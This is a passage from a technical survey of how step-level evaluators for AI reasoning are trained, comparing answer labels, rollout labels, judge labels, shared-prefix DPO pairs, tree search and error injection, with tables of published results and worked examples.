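How much this matters depends on how common such traces are. The 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which Lee and Hockenmaier also cite, is easy to mistake for a share of all traces, but Zheng and colleagues counted only those with correct answers, as they did for their other problem sets:

| Problem set | Traces with the correct answer | Of these, traces with an error | Share |
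| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

In answer-labelled pairs, every winner comes from the traces with correct answers, and 51.8% of those traces in Omni-MATH contain errors. They make up 25.9% of all 1,000 Omni-MATH traces, but that figure means little because the team deliberately chose equal numbers of traces with right and wrong answers. If one drew pairs from these traces at random, the winner would be free of errors in 96.5% of GSM8K pairs but only 48.2% of Omni-MATH pairs. In the remaining pairs both traces are flawed, and training on the label teaches the evaluator to prefer the one with the correct final answer.

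The loser's label is much more reliable than the winner's. In fewer than 1% of cases, annotators approved every step of a trace that reached a wrong answer, and the team discarded those traces. Almost all the errors in answer labels are therefore among the winners.

The share of winners that contain a false statement may be lower than 51.8%, because the annotators also counted missing conditions and missing justifications as errors. The rise with difficulty is more robust, as it appears for every model that wrote the traces. This complicates training because answer labels are least informative about the reasoning on hard problems, where an evaluator would be most useful.

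### Training for utility and testing for validity

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the two targets directly, using ordinary process reward models instead of DPO. They started each evaluator from the same 7-billion-parameter maths model and varied the source of the step labels. For utility labels, they ran rollouts on 860,000 traces and counted a step as good if any of eight completions reached the correct answer. For validity labels, a 72-billion-parameter language model judged each step of the same traces. They also used PRM800K, an existing dataset of human judgements.

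| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (utility) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge (validity) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (validity) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three evaluators rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence because the three averages lie within one percentage point and all fall below majority voting, at 66.2%. The gap on ProcessBench is far larger, and the evaluator with the least training data scored highest there.

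The results by difficulty suggest why. On GSM8K, the utility-trained evaluator was the best of the three, with an F1 of 74.0. On Omni-MATH, its F1 dropped to 19.8 and it accepted only 54.4% of error-free traces, while the evaluator trained with judge labels on the same training traces accepted 95.4%. We would expect this if hard problems have many valid prefixes from which all eight rollouts fail. Such steps would be labelled bad, and the evaluator would learn to reject similar ones.

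Traces with correct answers and faulty steps are a more specific test. On the 259 such traces from Omni-MATH, an evaluator trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of rollout labels, found the error in 1.2% of cases, while the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also tested two evaluators built with the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues, which learn from labels on whole traces. These found the error in 20.1% and 20.8% of cases, but they also rejected more than three quarters of the error-free Omni-MATH traces, so their scores are weak evidence that they can identify errors.

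In over 40% of the traces, both log-ratio evaluators gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. The soft-value formula predicts a similar pattern at small β, where most of a wrong trace's value is lost only at the answer. But two process reward models that don't use log-ratios showed the same pattern, so β can't fully explain it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute it to tuning evaluators for best-of-N accuracy, which rewards them for recognising answers.

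The choice of target also affects how to combine step scores. If each score is the probability that one step is valid, multiplying them makes sense because each step adds its own risk. If each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one takes the whole trace into account, and multiplying them counts the same risks repeatedly. In the experiments, the last score worked best for utility-trained evaluators, while the product or the minimum suited the others. The best-of-8 figures in the table all use the product, so they probably understate how well the utility-trained evaluator could do.

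Researchers can also check the two kinds of label against each other. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the traces for which rollouts and the judge agreed on the position of the error, about 40% of the data. Training on this smaller set gave roughly the same ProcessBench performance as training on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter evaluator, trained with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, so better error detection did not make selection worse. A survey from August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treats error detection and selection as different properties and recommends reporting a step-level score alongside answer accuracy.

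### Correct and incorrect traces in all four combinations

Preference pairs can improve a solver even when they favour incorrect traces over correct ones, which might seem to suggest that answer labels hardly matter. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled traces for 3,500 maths problems from Nemotron-4B and used DPO to train a larger solver, Nemotron-8B. They built four sets of pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four raised the solver's accuracy on maths, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% (incorrect over incorrect) and 73.0% (correct over incorrect).

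A correct-over-incorrect pair and its reverse push the solver's probabilities in opposite directions. If both improve the solver, at least part of the gain cannot come from learning which answer is right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That would explain the gains from reversed pairs only if the incorrect winners were often better reasoned than the correct losers, or if simply training on such traces helps whatever their order. Checkpoint selection could also account for part of the gains, which are one or two points. For every set of pairs, Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from before training converged, and when scores are noisy, picking the best of several checkpoints favours the trained models over the untrained one.

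The order of a pair still matters for an evaluator. Swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of the margin that DPO tries to increase. Suppose an evaluator trained on correct-over-incorrect pairs ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. If another evaluator learned the reversed labels equally well, it would rank only 30% correctly, and best-of-N selection with it would be worse than picking at random. A solver, however, could improve with either order. The experiment did not test how the trained models rank traces, so it can't show whether answer labels make good evaluators.

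It does suggest that DPO responds to differences between traces other than the answer, and an evaluator can respond to these too. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues labelled traces from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred over traces from a 3-billion one, and had a judge rate both on five qualities. Training the solver on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in quality worked about as well as training it on all 16,500. The most consistently useful quality for choosing pairs was step coherence, or whether each step follows logically from the one before. This is close to validity, but the result is again about a solver, not an evaluator.

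### Pairs ranked by gain in solve rate

Two evaluators from 2026 replace answer labels with something more specific. Both add an output layer that gives a single score and train it with the Bradley–Terry loss instead of DPO, but their pairs could also be used with DPO.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, prefer the prefix that helps solvers more. They define the gain of prefix p on problem x for solver s as

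g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) − q_s(x, ∅)

where q_s(x, p) is the solver's success rate from the prefix and q_s(x, ∅) is its success rate from the bare problem. If the weak solver gets Mia's problem right half the time, the prefix that ends in 18 has a gain of 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. A prefix with a success rate of 0.75 has a gain of +0.25.

Zhou and colleagues cut 20,000 traces at several points, from 10% to 90% of their length, always before the final answer. Six small solvers then each wrote eight rollouts from every prefix. Because the solvers differ in ability, the researchers rescaled each solver's gains to a common range before averaging them. They dropped pairs on which the solvers disagreed or there was too little evidence, which left 280,000 pairs. Some pairs compare two points in the same trace. Others compare prefixes of nearly equal length from different traces, so that the evaluator can't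 simply reward length.

Zhou and colleagues present gain as an alternative to value, the plain success rate from a prefix, but the distinction disappears within a pair. Both prefixes belong to the same problem, so q_s(x, ∅) cancels from the difference between their gains, just as Z(x) cancels from the DPO loss. In the example, the difference is 0.625 with or without the baseline. The rescaling changes how much each solver counts but doesn't bring the baseline back. The pairs therefore rank prefixes by their average utility for six solvers, and any advantage over other value-based evaluators must come from something else, such as the variety of solvers or the filtering.

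With Llama-3.1-8B as the solver and 100 candidates, search guided by this evaluator solved 73.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 65.6% for the best rival and 53.0% for an evaluator trained to predict values from the same pool of prefixes. In reinforcement learning, adding the evaluator's score to a reward for correct answers raised the trained solver's average accuracy from 55.2% to 58.1%.

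The same work gives direct evidence that utility depends on the solver. An evaluator that gave more weight to the weaker solvers among the six was better at choosing traces from Llama-3.1-8B, while one that favoured the stronger solvers was better with the more capable Qwen2.5-32B. Since none of these tests checks the steps, they don't show whether the evaluator would penalise a prefix like "3 + 5 = 8 dollars left", which can raise a weak solver's success rate by leading it to the right number.

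If such pairs were used with DPO, the steps shared by two prefixes of the same trace would cancel, so the margin would depend only on the steps that the longer prefix adds. The pair would then show directly whether those steps made success more or less likely.

### Pairs drawn only from correct traces

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and compare only traces with verified correct answers. They sampled the traces from several families of reasoning models on 64,000 maths and science problems. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged which of two traces was better. An evaluator trained on these pairs, the Thinking Reward Model, can't succeed by recognising correct answers, because both traces always have one.

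Reasoning models often write long traces in which they try an idea, abandon it and return to an earlier point. To make these traces comparable, the method first turns each one into a graph that shows which steps build on which. The judge compares summaries of the two graphs for overall structure, then compares the steps on the main path to each answer for local quality. The criteria at both levels are effectiveness, which includes sound logic and correct calculation, and efficiency, which means avoiding repetition and needless detours. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran each comparison several times with the traces in both orders and kept only the pairs with a consistent winner, which gave 103,000 training pairs.

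With these labels, Mia's four-step solution should beat "3 + 5 = 8". It should also beat a valid solution that checks every sum three times, so the winner isn't always the more valid trace. A terse trace with a small gap might beat a complete but rambling one. The labels are also only as reliable as the judge that produced them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test becomes circular when the same judge supplies the training reward and does the final grading. The 1,500 held-out validation pairs came from the same judge as the training pairs, so agreement with them can't show that its preferences were sound.

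Accuracy on answers is a more independent check, and a demanding one here because the evaluator's training data contained no traces with wrong answers. Choosing among traces with the Thinking Reward Model improved results by up to 19.3%, and using it as an additional reward in reinforcement learning improved the trained solvers by up to 3.9%. Both figures are best cases, but the selection result suggests that the qualities the judge selects for among correct traces are also more common in correct traces than in wrong ones. The evaluator could still give a high score to a polished trace with a wrong answer, because no training pair had such a trace as the loser.

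## Sampling rival continuations from a shared prefix

Whichever rule picks the winner, two traces that a solver samples separately usually differ from the first sentence onwards. They may use another method, another order of steps or just other words, and a single label has to cover all of it. Shared-prefix pairs narrow the comparison. The general procedure is:

1. Choose a prefix, usually the first few steps of a trace that the solver has already written.
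2. Sample several continuations from it. Each can be a single step or run all the way to an answer.
3. Estimate the quality of each continuation from its final answer, from rollouts or with a judge.
4. Keep a good continuation as the winner and a bad one as the loser. If none is clearly better than the rest, discard the prefix.

Most published versions of this procedure train solvers, so their results are only indirect evidence about evaluators.

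### Why the shared steps drop out of the loss

Let h be the prefix, which consists of problem x and the shared steps s, and let w and l be the two continuations. The probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm splits at the branching point:

log π(s, w | x) = log π(s | x) + log π(w | h)

The same holds for l and for the reference model. Substituting this into the DPO margin gives

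margin = β [log(π_θ(s|x) / π_ref(s|x)) + log(π_θ(w|h) / π_ref(w|h))] − β [log(π_θ(s|x) / π_ref(s|x)) + log(π_θ(l|h) / π_ref(l|h))]

The first term in each bracket is the same, which leaves

margin = β log(π_θ(w|h) / π_ref(w|h)) − β log(π_θ(l|h) / π_ref(l|h))

In the pair where both traces of Mia's problem begin with 12 and 10, suppose the log-ratios add up to 0.3 over these shared steps, 0.5 over the rest of the correct trace and −0.9 over the rest of the trace that answers 18. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.08 and −0.06, so the margin is 0.14. The margin would still be 0.14 if the shared steps contributed 3 or −3.

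The gradients of the shared terms also cancel, so the pair does not directly train the probabilities of the shared steps. Their scores can still drift because every token uses the same network weights, and nothing in the pair corrects that drift. If all of an evaluator's training pairs branch late, it gets no direct training on early steps. Branching at many different depths fixes this.

The cancellation of the shared steps relies on summing log-ratios over tokens. If an implementation instead averages them over each trace's length, the cancellation fails whenever the lengths differ. For example, if the log-ratios of the shared steps sum to 2, and the preferred trace has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the shared steps add 2/40 − 2/50 = 0.01 to the margin. Training can then increase the margin by changing steps that both traces contain. Averaging over only the tokens after the branch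 avoids this.

### One step or everything after it

After the branch, a pair can compare either the next step alone or the whole continuation. Whole continuations are easier to label because their final answers determine the winner, and they run to the end, as the derivation of prefix values requires. But the label is only weak evidence about which step was better at the branch. Suppose a solver succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 40% of the time after step B, and we sample one completion from each. The completion through A is right and the other wrong 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the reverse happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The remaining 48% of the time, both are right or both are wrong, which gives no pair. So the winner contains the worse step in 31% of the pairs we keep.

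The label is still correct about the finished traces, and over many pairs the better step leads to the preferred trace more often. But the loss can assign credit to any token after the branch, including a mistake five steps later that had nothing to do with the choice between A and B.

With a step pair, the loss covers only the tokens of one step, but a person or an automated method has to judge an unfinished trace. DPO then treats that judgement as the reward for the step. The quality of the evaluator depends on how this judgement is made, and the main methods differ mostly in how they make it.

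### Branching at the first wrong step

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained solvers on pairs of single steps. They took traces that ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step. That step became the rejected one, and the steps before it became the prefix. They then had the solver write several new completions from the prefix, and used the first step of one that reached the correct answer as the preferred step.

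If the solver itself writes 12 + 10 = 24 as the third step of Mia's problem, that step is the loser. A new completion from the first two steps might continue with 12 + 10 = 22 and end at 8, which makes 12 + 10 = 22 the winner. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss on the winner and loser, given the shared prefix.

The loser has failed a check of validity, but the winner has only led to the right answer once, which is weak evidence of utility and doesn't guarantee validity. Lai and colleagues recognise this problem and allow for GPT-4 or a person to check the winners too. The prefix also never contains an error, so the training data doesn't show an evaluator how to score steps that follow a mistake. This matters less on tests such as ProcessBench, which only require finding the first error.

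Lai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 pairs for each. These are the trained solvers' accuracies on the MATH test set:

| Solver | Before preference training | DPO on whole traces | DPO on single steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test has 5,000 problems, so the sampling error of each figure is about 0.7 points. The smaller solver's gain is therefore slight, while the larger solver's is harder to attribute to chance. Their explanation is that most wrong traces begin with correct steps, so rejecting the whole trace also makes those steps less probable.

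Lai and colleagues used 3,000 held-out examples to check how often the trained models ranked pairs correctly, which is the study's one result about evaluation. The model trained on whole traces did poorly, and its margins soon stopped growing. This supports training evaluators on step pairs, though the test favours this approach if the held-out pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs. The test also didn't measure which model would choose better among complete solutions.

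They also found that the 7B solver scored higher when it wrote its own winners (55.8%) than when GPT-4 corrected the wrong steps (55.1%). They attribute this to the low probability of GPT-4's text under the reference model, which training struggles to raise. If GPT-4 writes every winner and the solver every loser, an evaluator trained on those pairs can also lower its loss just by recognising which model wrote the text.

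According to *CPL* (2024), pairs built around the first error explore too little of the space of possible traces. *CPL* also adds to the DPO loss an estimate of how much better one step is than the other, so that larger differences count for more. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses all the steps in a trace instead of a single step, with rewards supplied by a process reward model. Both methods train solvers.

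### Continuing a correct prefix at a rising temperature

Finding the first error requires a judge. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, avoid needing one by making the solver go wrong partway through a correct trace. They take a trace that reached the right answer, cut it at a random step and let the solver continue from there at a higher temperature. The temperature divides the network's raw outputs before the softmax, so values above 1 make unlikely tokens more common. For example, a temperature of 1.4 changes two tokens' probabilities from 90% and 10% to about 83% and 17%.

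Sampling at a constantly high temperature sometimes produced garbled text, which is useless as an example of bad reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore started at a temperature of 1.1 for the first new step and raised it by 0.05 at each further step, up to 1.4. They sampled until a continuation reached a wrong answer, then used that continuation as the rejected one in the preference pair. Higher temperatures save computation on easy problems, since a solver that succeeds 95% of the time from a prefix would otherwise need about 20 attempts to produce one failure.

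The method trains a solver, using a DPO loss that covers everything after the branch. Lu and colleagues mix the shared-prefix pairs with about 13,000 ordinary pairs of whole traces. They report improvements over ordinary DPO for three 7-billion-parameter starting models. A 20-billion-parameter solver trained with the method reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH.

The method guarantees only that something after the branch led to a wrong answer. Despite its name, it doesn't control where the error occurs, and the first new steps may well be correct. It also assumes that the original trace is correct throughout. Lu and colleagues checked 87 traces with right answers and found errors in 2 of their 369 steps, after excluding traces that contained words like "error" or "apologies". Errors were much more common in the MATH traces that Zheng and colleagues labelled, where 18.8% of those with correct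 answers contained one. The solvers, problems and standards of checking all differed, so the assumption is worth testing again on harder problems.

An evaluator could also learn to penalise unusual wording instead of faulty reasoning, because losers sampled at a higher temperature contain more unusual tokens than the winners. A simple check is to sample a second set of losers at normal temperature and see whether the evaluator still ranks them below the winners.

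Lu and colleagues offer two examples as evidence that their model locates errors. In one, a trace misreads "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), and the model's token scores single out that expression, but an ordinary DPO model's do not. According to the caption, darker shading means a higher implicit reward, which would mean that the model rewards the mistake. The colour key may be reversed, but two selected examples would be weak evidence either way.

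### Labelling steps by rollouts

If neither a judge nor the answer of a single continuation is good enough for labelling candidate steps, one can run several rollouts from each step, as in the Math-Shepherd data. Each step's label can be the fraction of its rollouts that succeed, or a pass if at least one succeeds.

The estimates are noisy. Suppose again that the true success rates after steps A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, and that each step gets eight rollouts. Each rollout from A succeeds with probability 0.6, and each rollout from B fails with probability 0.6. The number of A's successes plus B's failures therefore behaves like the number of heads in 16 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The two steps tie if this total is exactly 8, and they are ranked in the wrong order if it is lower. Each of these happens about 14% of the time, so the estimates rank the steps correctly only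 72% of the time. With 32 rollouts per step, the order is wrong 4% of the time and tied 3% of the time, but the labels take four times as much compute.

Another option is to keep a pair only if the two counts differ by some minimum amount. For A and B with eight rollouts each, this gives:

| Minimum difference in successes | Share of pairs kept | Wrong order among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
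| 1 | 86% | 17% |
| 2 | 59% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | 3% |

A stricter threshold gives cleaner labels, but the surviving pairs mostly involve steps that matter a great deal, so the evaluator sees few close decisions. Discarding close pairs also removes some useful information. If comparable pairs occurred many times and we kept every one that was not tied, 17% of the labels would be reversed and the DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6. Steps that differ more would have fewer reversals and a larger best margin. The model can therefore learn how close the steps are from the frequency of reversals, provided that it sees enough similar pairs to average over them.

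Choosing the best and worst of several candidate steps makes the noise worse. If a prefix has five candidate steps that all succeed exactly half the time, the highest and lowest success counts out of eight will differ by 3.2 on average. A threshold of 3 that looks safe for comparing two steps would then often pair steps of equal quality.

Marking a step as good if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds hides most of the difference between A and B. Both are nearly always marked good, B 98% of the time and A more than 99.9%. A step with a success rate of only 0.1 is marked good 57% of the time. The rule mainly identifies steps from which the solver has almost no chance of succeeding, which is sensible if the aim is to find fatal errors.

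Training a process reward model on many rollout labels and using its scores to choose pairs reduces the noise, because the model averages over similar steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds the pairs for its Step-DPO baseline this way, with eight completions per step. Even with averaging, the scores still measure a step's utility rather than its validity.

### Tree search

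The number of rollouts grows quickly. A problem with ten steps, five candidates at each step and eight rollouts per candidate needs 400 completions. Monte Carlo tree search allocates rollouts selectively. It keeps a tree whose nodes are prefixes and whose branches are candidate steps, and each new completion updates the estimated value of every step on the path that led to it.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, use the solver both to propose steps and to grade them. At each node, the search moves to the candidate with the highest

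Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the candidate's estimated value, p is the solver's probability for that step with a penalty for length, N is the number of visits to the current node, n is the number of visits to the candidate and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and N = 16. A candidate with Q = 0.5, p = 0.4 and 11 visits scores 0.63, while one with Q = 0.3, p = 0.3 and 2 visits scores 0.70. The search therefore tries the second candidate again, even though its estimated value is lower.

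A finished trace gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The solver also rates the correctness of each partial trace, and its confidence counts towards the reward. At every depth of the finished tree, Xie and colleagues pair the candidate step with the highest Q value against the one with the lowest. They train the solver on these pairs and repeat the search with the improved solver, so that the next pairs contain its current mistakes.

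Bad steps get few visits, which makes the estimated value of the loser less certain than that of the winner. Xie and colleagues allow for wrong labels by using a version of DPO that assigns some weight to the opposite order. If m is the margin and n_w and n_l are the visits to the winner and loser, the loss is

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m), where α = n_l / (n_w + n_l)

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − α, which means m = log(n_w / n_l). With 11 visits to the winner and 2 to the loser, the best margin is 1.7, so the loss doesn't keep falling as the margin grows, as it does in ordinary DPO when one side always wins. But if the search visited the loser more often than the winner, the best margin is negative, and training pushes towards the opposite of the label.

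The method raised a Mistral-7B solver's accuracy from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH. Pairs of whole traces, collected with a comparable amount of computation, gave 79.7% and 32.9%, so the step pairs had no clear advantage in maths. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the step pairs did much better than the whole-trace pairs (74.8% compared with 63.1%).

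Inaccurate labels probably explain much of the weak result in maths. When Xie and colleagues gave the search the reference solutions, label accuracy rose from 81.2% to 97.9% and the solver's MATH score reached 34.7%. They also measured how well the solver's confidence separates correct from incorrect reasoning, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For MATH, it scored 76.6 when the prompt included an example answer and 48.1 when it didn't. A solver whose confidence doesn't separate right steps from wrong ones adds little to the search, and any evaluator trained on the resulting pairs would learn its mistakes.

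*TPO* (2024) also trains a solver on trees, but it learns from a ranked list of branches instead of one winner and one loser. Tree-PLV (He et al., 2024) is closer to this report's subject because it trains a verifier. It builds reasoning trees with best-first search, which always extends the most promising prefix, and uses pairs of steps from the trees as preference data.

### An evaluator that chooses an agent's next action

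Zhai and colleagues ran the most direct test of training an evaluator with DPO on shared-prefix pairs. They trained step-level Q-value models on two tasks outside maths: WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and HotPotQA, a set of questions to answer by searching Wikipedia. The shared prefix is the instruction plus all the actions and observations so far. On WebShop, the final reward is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the purchase matches the instruction. On HotPotQA, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

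To collect pairs, an agent built on the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini ran a tree search with five candidate actions at each point and at most 30 rounds per task, stopping early if it found a perfect result. Each pair contrasted the action on the best path with the lowest-valued candidate. Zhai and colleagues used preferences instead of predicting the values directly because such a short search estimates values poorly but can often still distinguish a good action from a bad one.

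The evaluator is a separate model, Phi-1.5, trained with the DPO loss on single actions at β = 0.1. At test time, the agent proposes five actions, and the evaluator picks the one with the highest log-ratio of its own probability to the reference model's. The paper's formula for this ratio uses the winner's probability from one model and the loser's from the other, presumably a misprint, since there is no winner or loser at test time.

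These are the average rewards on 100 test tasks for each dataset:

| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with evaluator | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The evaluator in every row was trained on Phi-3-mini's actions, so it carries over to stronger agents, though with smaller gains. The agents are old, but comparing each one with and without the evaluator is still informative. With 100 yes-or-no results, the sampling error is about 5 points, so the improvements of 4 and 6 points on HotPotQA could be chance.

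One demanding baseline takes the best of five Phi-3-mini attempts at each task, chosen by true reward. It scored 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA. The evaluator clearly beat it on WebShop without access to true rewards at test time, but on HotPotQA the two differed by only one question.

Zhai and colleagues also trained an evaluator on pairs of whole trajectories. With five candidates per action on WebShop, the agent scored 0.50 with this evaluator and 0.61 with the one trained on single actions. With seven candidates, the scores were 0.51 and 0.63. This is the cleanest evidence in favour of shared-prefix pairs, because both evaluators scored candidates for the same agent and their scores were used in the same way. However, a tree yields a pair at every depth, so the evaluator trained on single actions may also have had more pairs to learn from.

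On held-out pairs, the step-level evaluator agreed with the search 83% of the time for WebShop and 67% for HotPotQA. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the search. A binary reward and a search that stops at the first success leave many actions with rough estimates, which would help explain the lower figure for HotPotQA. Even so, fewer than 400 pairs improved the HotPotQA agent substantially.

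### Step pairs and advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

There is also a theoretical reason to expect step pairs to teach a model which steps matter. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, express it through the advantage of a step, which is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. They prove that DPO on suitable step pairs has the same optimal solver as a form of reinforcement learning that imitates the reference model's steps but weights each one by its advantage:

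maximise E[ Σ_i log π(y_i | h_i) · exp(A(h_i, y_i) / β) ]

Here y_i is the i-th step, h_i is the prefix before it, A is the advantage, and the average runs over traces from the reference model. The best solver for this objective is

π*(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) · exp(A(h, y) / β) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the DPO solution with the prefix in place of the problem and the advantage in place of the reward. The proof therefore only needs pairs whose members both come from the reference model at the same prefix, and whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the advantages as scores. As with the gains of Zhou and colleagues, the success rate before the step cancels within a pair, so only the success rates after it matter.

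Suppose the solver succeeds 75% of the time from the prefix with 12 and 10. It continues with 12 + 10 = 22 in about 76% of samples and then succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise it writes 30 − 12 = 18 and succeeds 10% of the time. The advantages of the two steps are +0.20 and −0.65. At β = 1, the optimal solver writes 12 + 10 = 22 in 88% of samples instead of 76%, and at β = 0.1 it does so in more than 99.9%.

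Although the theorem is about training solvers, it also shows what the same model would measure as an evaluator. Rearranging the formula gives

β log(π*(y | h) / π_ref(y | h)) = A(h, y) − β log Z(h)

so the score of a step is its advantage minus a constant that depends only on the prefix. In the example at β = 1, the constant is about 0.06 and the two scores are +0.14 and −0.71. The evaluator would penalise the step that leaves out the notebooks because it makes failure likely, even though the subtraction is correct.

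The main experiment uses a looser construction. Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new maths problems with solutions, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and LLaMA 2-7B on them as solvers. For each problem, they sampled eight wrong traces from the solver and estimated the value of each step by rollouts. They cut each wrong trace after the first step with the lowest value (the "first pit"), then used the shortened trace as the loser and a complete correct solution as the winner.

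On GSM8K and MATH, the solver trained on these pairs did as well as one trained by imitation alone on eight times as many synthetic problems. Adding the solver's own correct traces, without any rejected traces, was equivalent to doubling the number of problems. Ordinary DPO on randomly paired correct and incorrect traces did no better than imitation, even after tuning β. The solver's performance therefore depended heavily on how the rejected traces were built.

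These pairs differ from those in the theorem. The winner and loser don't share a prefix, so the log-ratios of the steps before the pit don't cancel, and the winner runs to the end while the loser stops early. Setlur and colleagues describe this version as an approximation. The eightfold gain shows that cutting wrong traces at a decisive step helps, but not whether the solver has learned the advantages that the theorem describes. *GPO* (2025) restates the theorem for steps drawn from the reference model. It reports that solvers trained with its own DPO variant, which concentrates on critical steps, scored between 1 and 7 points higher on seven measures than solvers trained with ordinary DPO.

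In the experiment, Setlur and colleagues also set a step's value to the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, rather than the plain success rate. For a success rate of p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^5. Rates of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.99 and 0.92, while a rate of 0.1 becomes 0.41 and a rate of 0 stays at 0. The estimates vary less from sample to sample because most steps have values near 1, and the lowest values identify steps from which the solver rarely recovers. As a target for an evaluator, this probability would have a milder form of the weakness found in marking a step good after one success.

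The argument depends on accurate advantages, but rollouts can bias the estimates systematically. One trace in the study calculates how much more money Betty needs for a 100-dollar wallet. It states that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, ignores this and still reaches the correct answer of 5. The estimated advantages correctly identify the useless step, because rollouts that continue from it often fail. But if a solver has learned to recover from such a step on the training problems, its rollouts succeed and the step looks good. Training then makes the step more common, and its estimated advantage rises further.

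Setlur and colleagues demonstrated a related failure on an artificial task, in which a small model has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one arm. Only the first move is difficult, because the rest of the path can be copied from the input. Step-level DPO corrected this move when the starting model had been trained only briefly, or until it performed best on held-out data. It did not help when the starting model had memorised the training graphs, because nearly every rollout succeeded and the results no longer singled out the difficult move. This is a reason to run rollouts for a reasoning evaluator on problems that the solver has not memorised.

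## Introducing errors into a correct trace

When a solver samples its own mistakes, someone still has to find out where they are. It is often cheaper to take a correct trace and put a mistake in, because whoever does this knows its position in advance and needs no rollouts. The procedure is:

1. Take a trace that is probably correct, such as a written solution from a dataset or a sampled trace with the right answer.
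2. Choose a step.
3. Alter it so that it no longer follows from the steps before it.
4. Confirm that the altered step is wrong.
5. Keep the old ending, write a new one or stop at the altered step.
6. Pair the result, as the loser, with the original.

The rising-temperature method of Lu and colleagues also turns a correct trace into an incorrect one, but the solver makes the mistake itself, at a point nobody chose. Perturbed traces suit validity labels because a step such as 12 + 10 = 24 is wrong whatever follows it, whereas its utility depends on how often a solver would notice the error and recover. Step 4 should guarantee that the label is right, but most of the researchers discussed below skip it or replace it with a weaker check.

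### Invalid proofs for guiding a search

The practice of introducing errors into correct traces predates DPO. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, needed an evaluator to guide a search through logical proofs. Each problem consists of a question and a list of statements. At every step, one language model selects statements from the list and another writes down what follows from them. They used two datasets, Proof Writer (puzzles about invented rules) and a set of school science questions adapted from EntailmentBank. Both include reference proofs but no wrong ones, and collecting invalid reasoning from people is expensive.

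They therefore made their own training examples from the reference proofs. They cut each proof after every step and labelled the result "correct". For the negative version, they replaced one of the last step's supporting statements with a random statement from the list and had the second model draw a conclusion from the altered selection. For instance, one Proof Writer step applies the rule that the lion is nice if something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion. If "the cow is rough" replaces "the cow visits the lion", one of the rule's conditions is missing, and whatever the model concludes probably doesn't follow. The negative example ends with that conclusion and has the label "incorrect".

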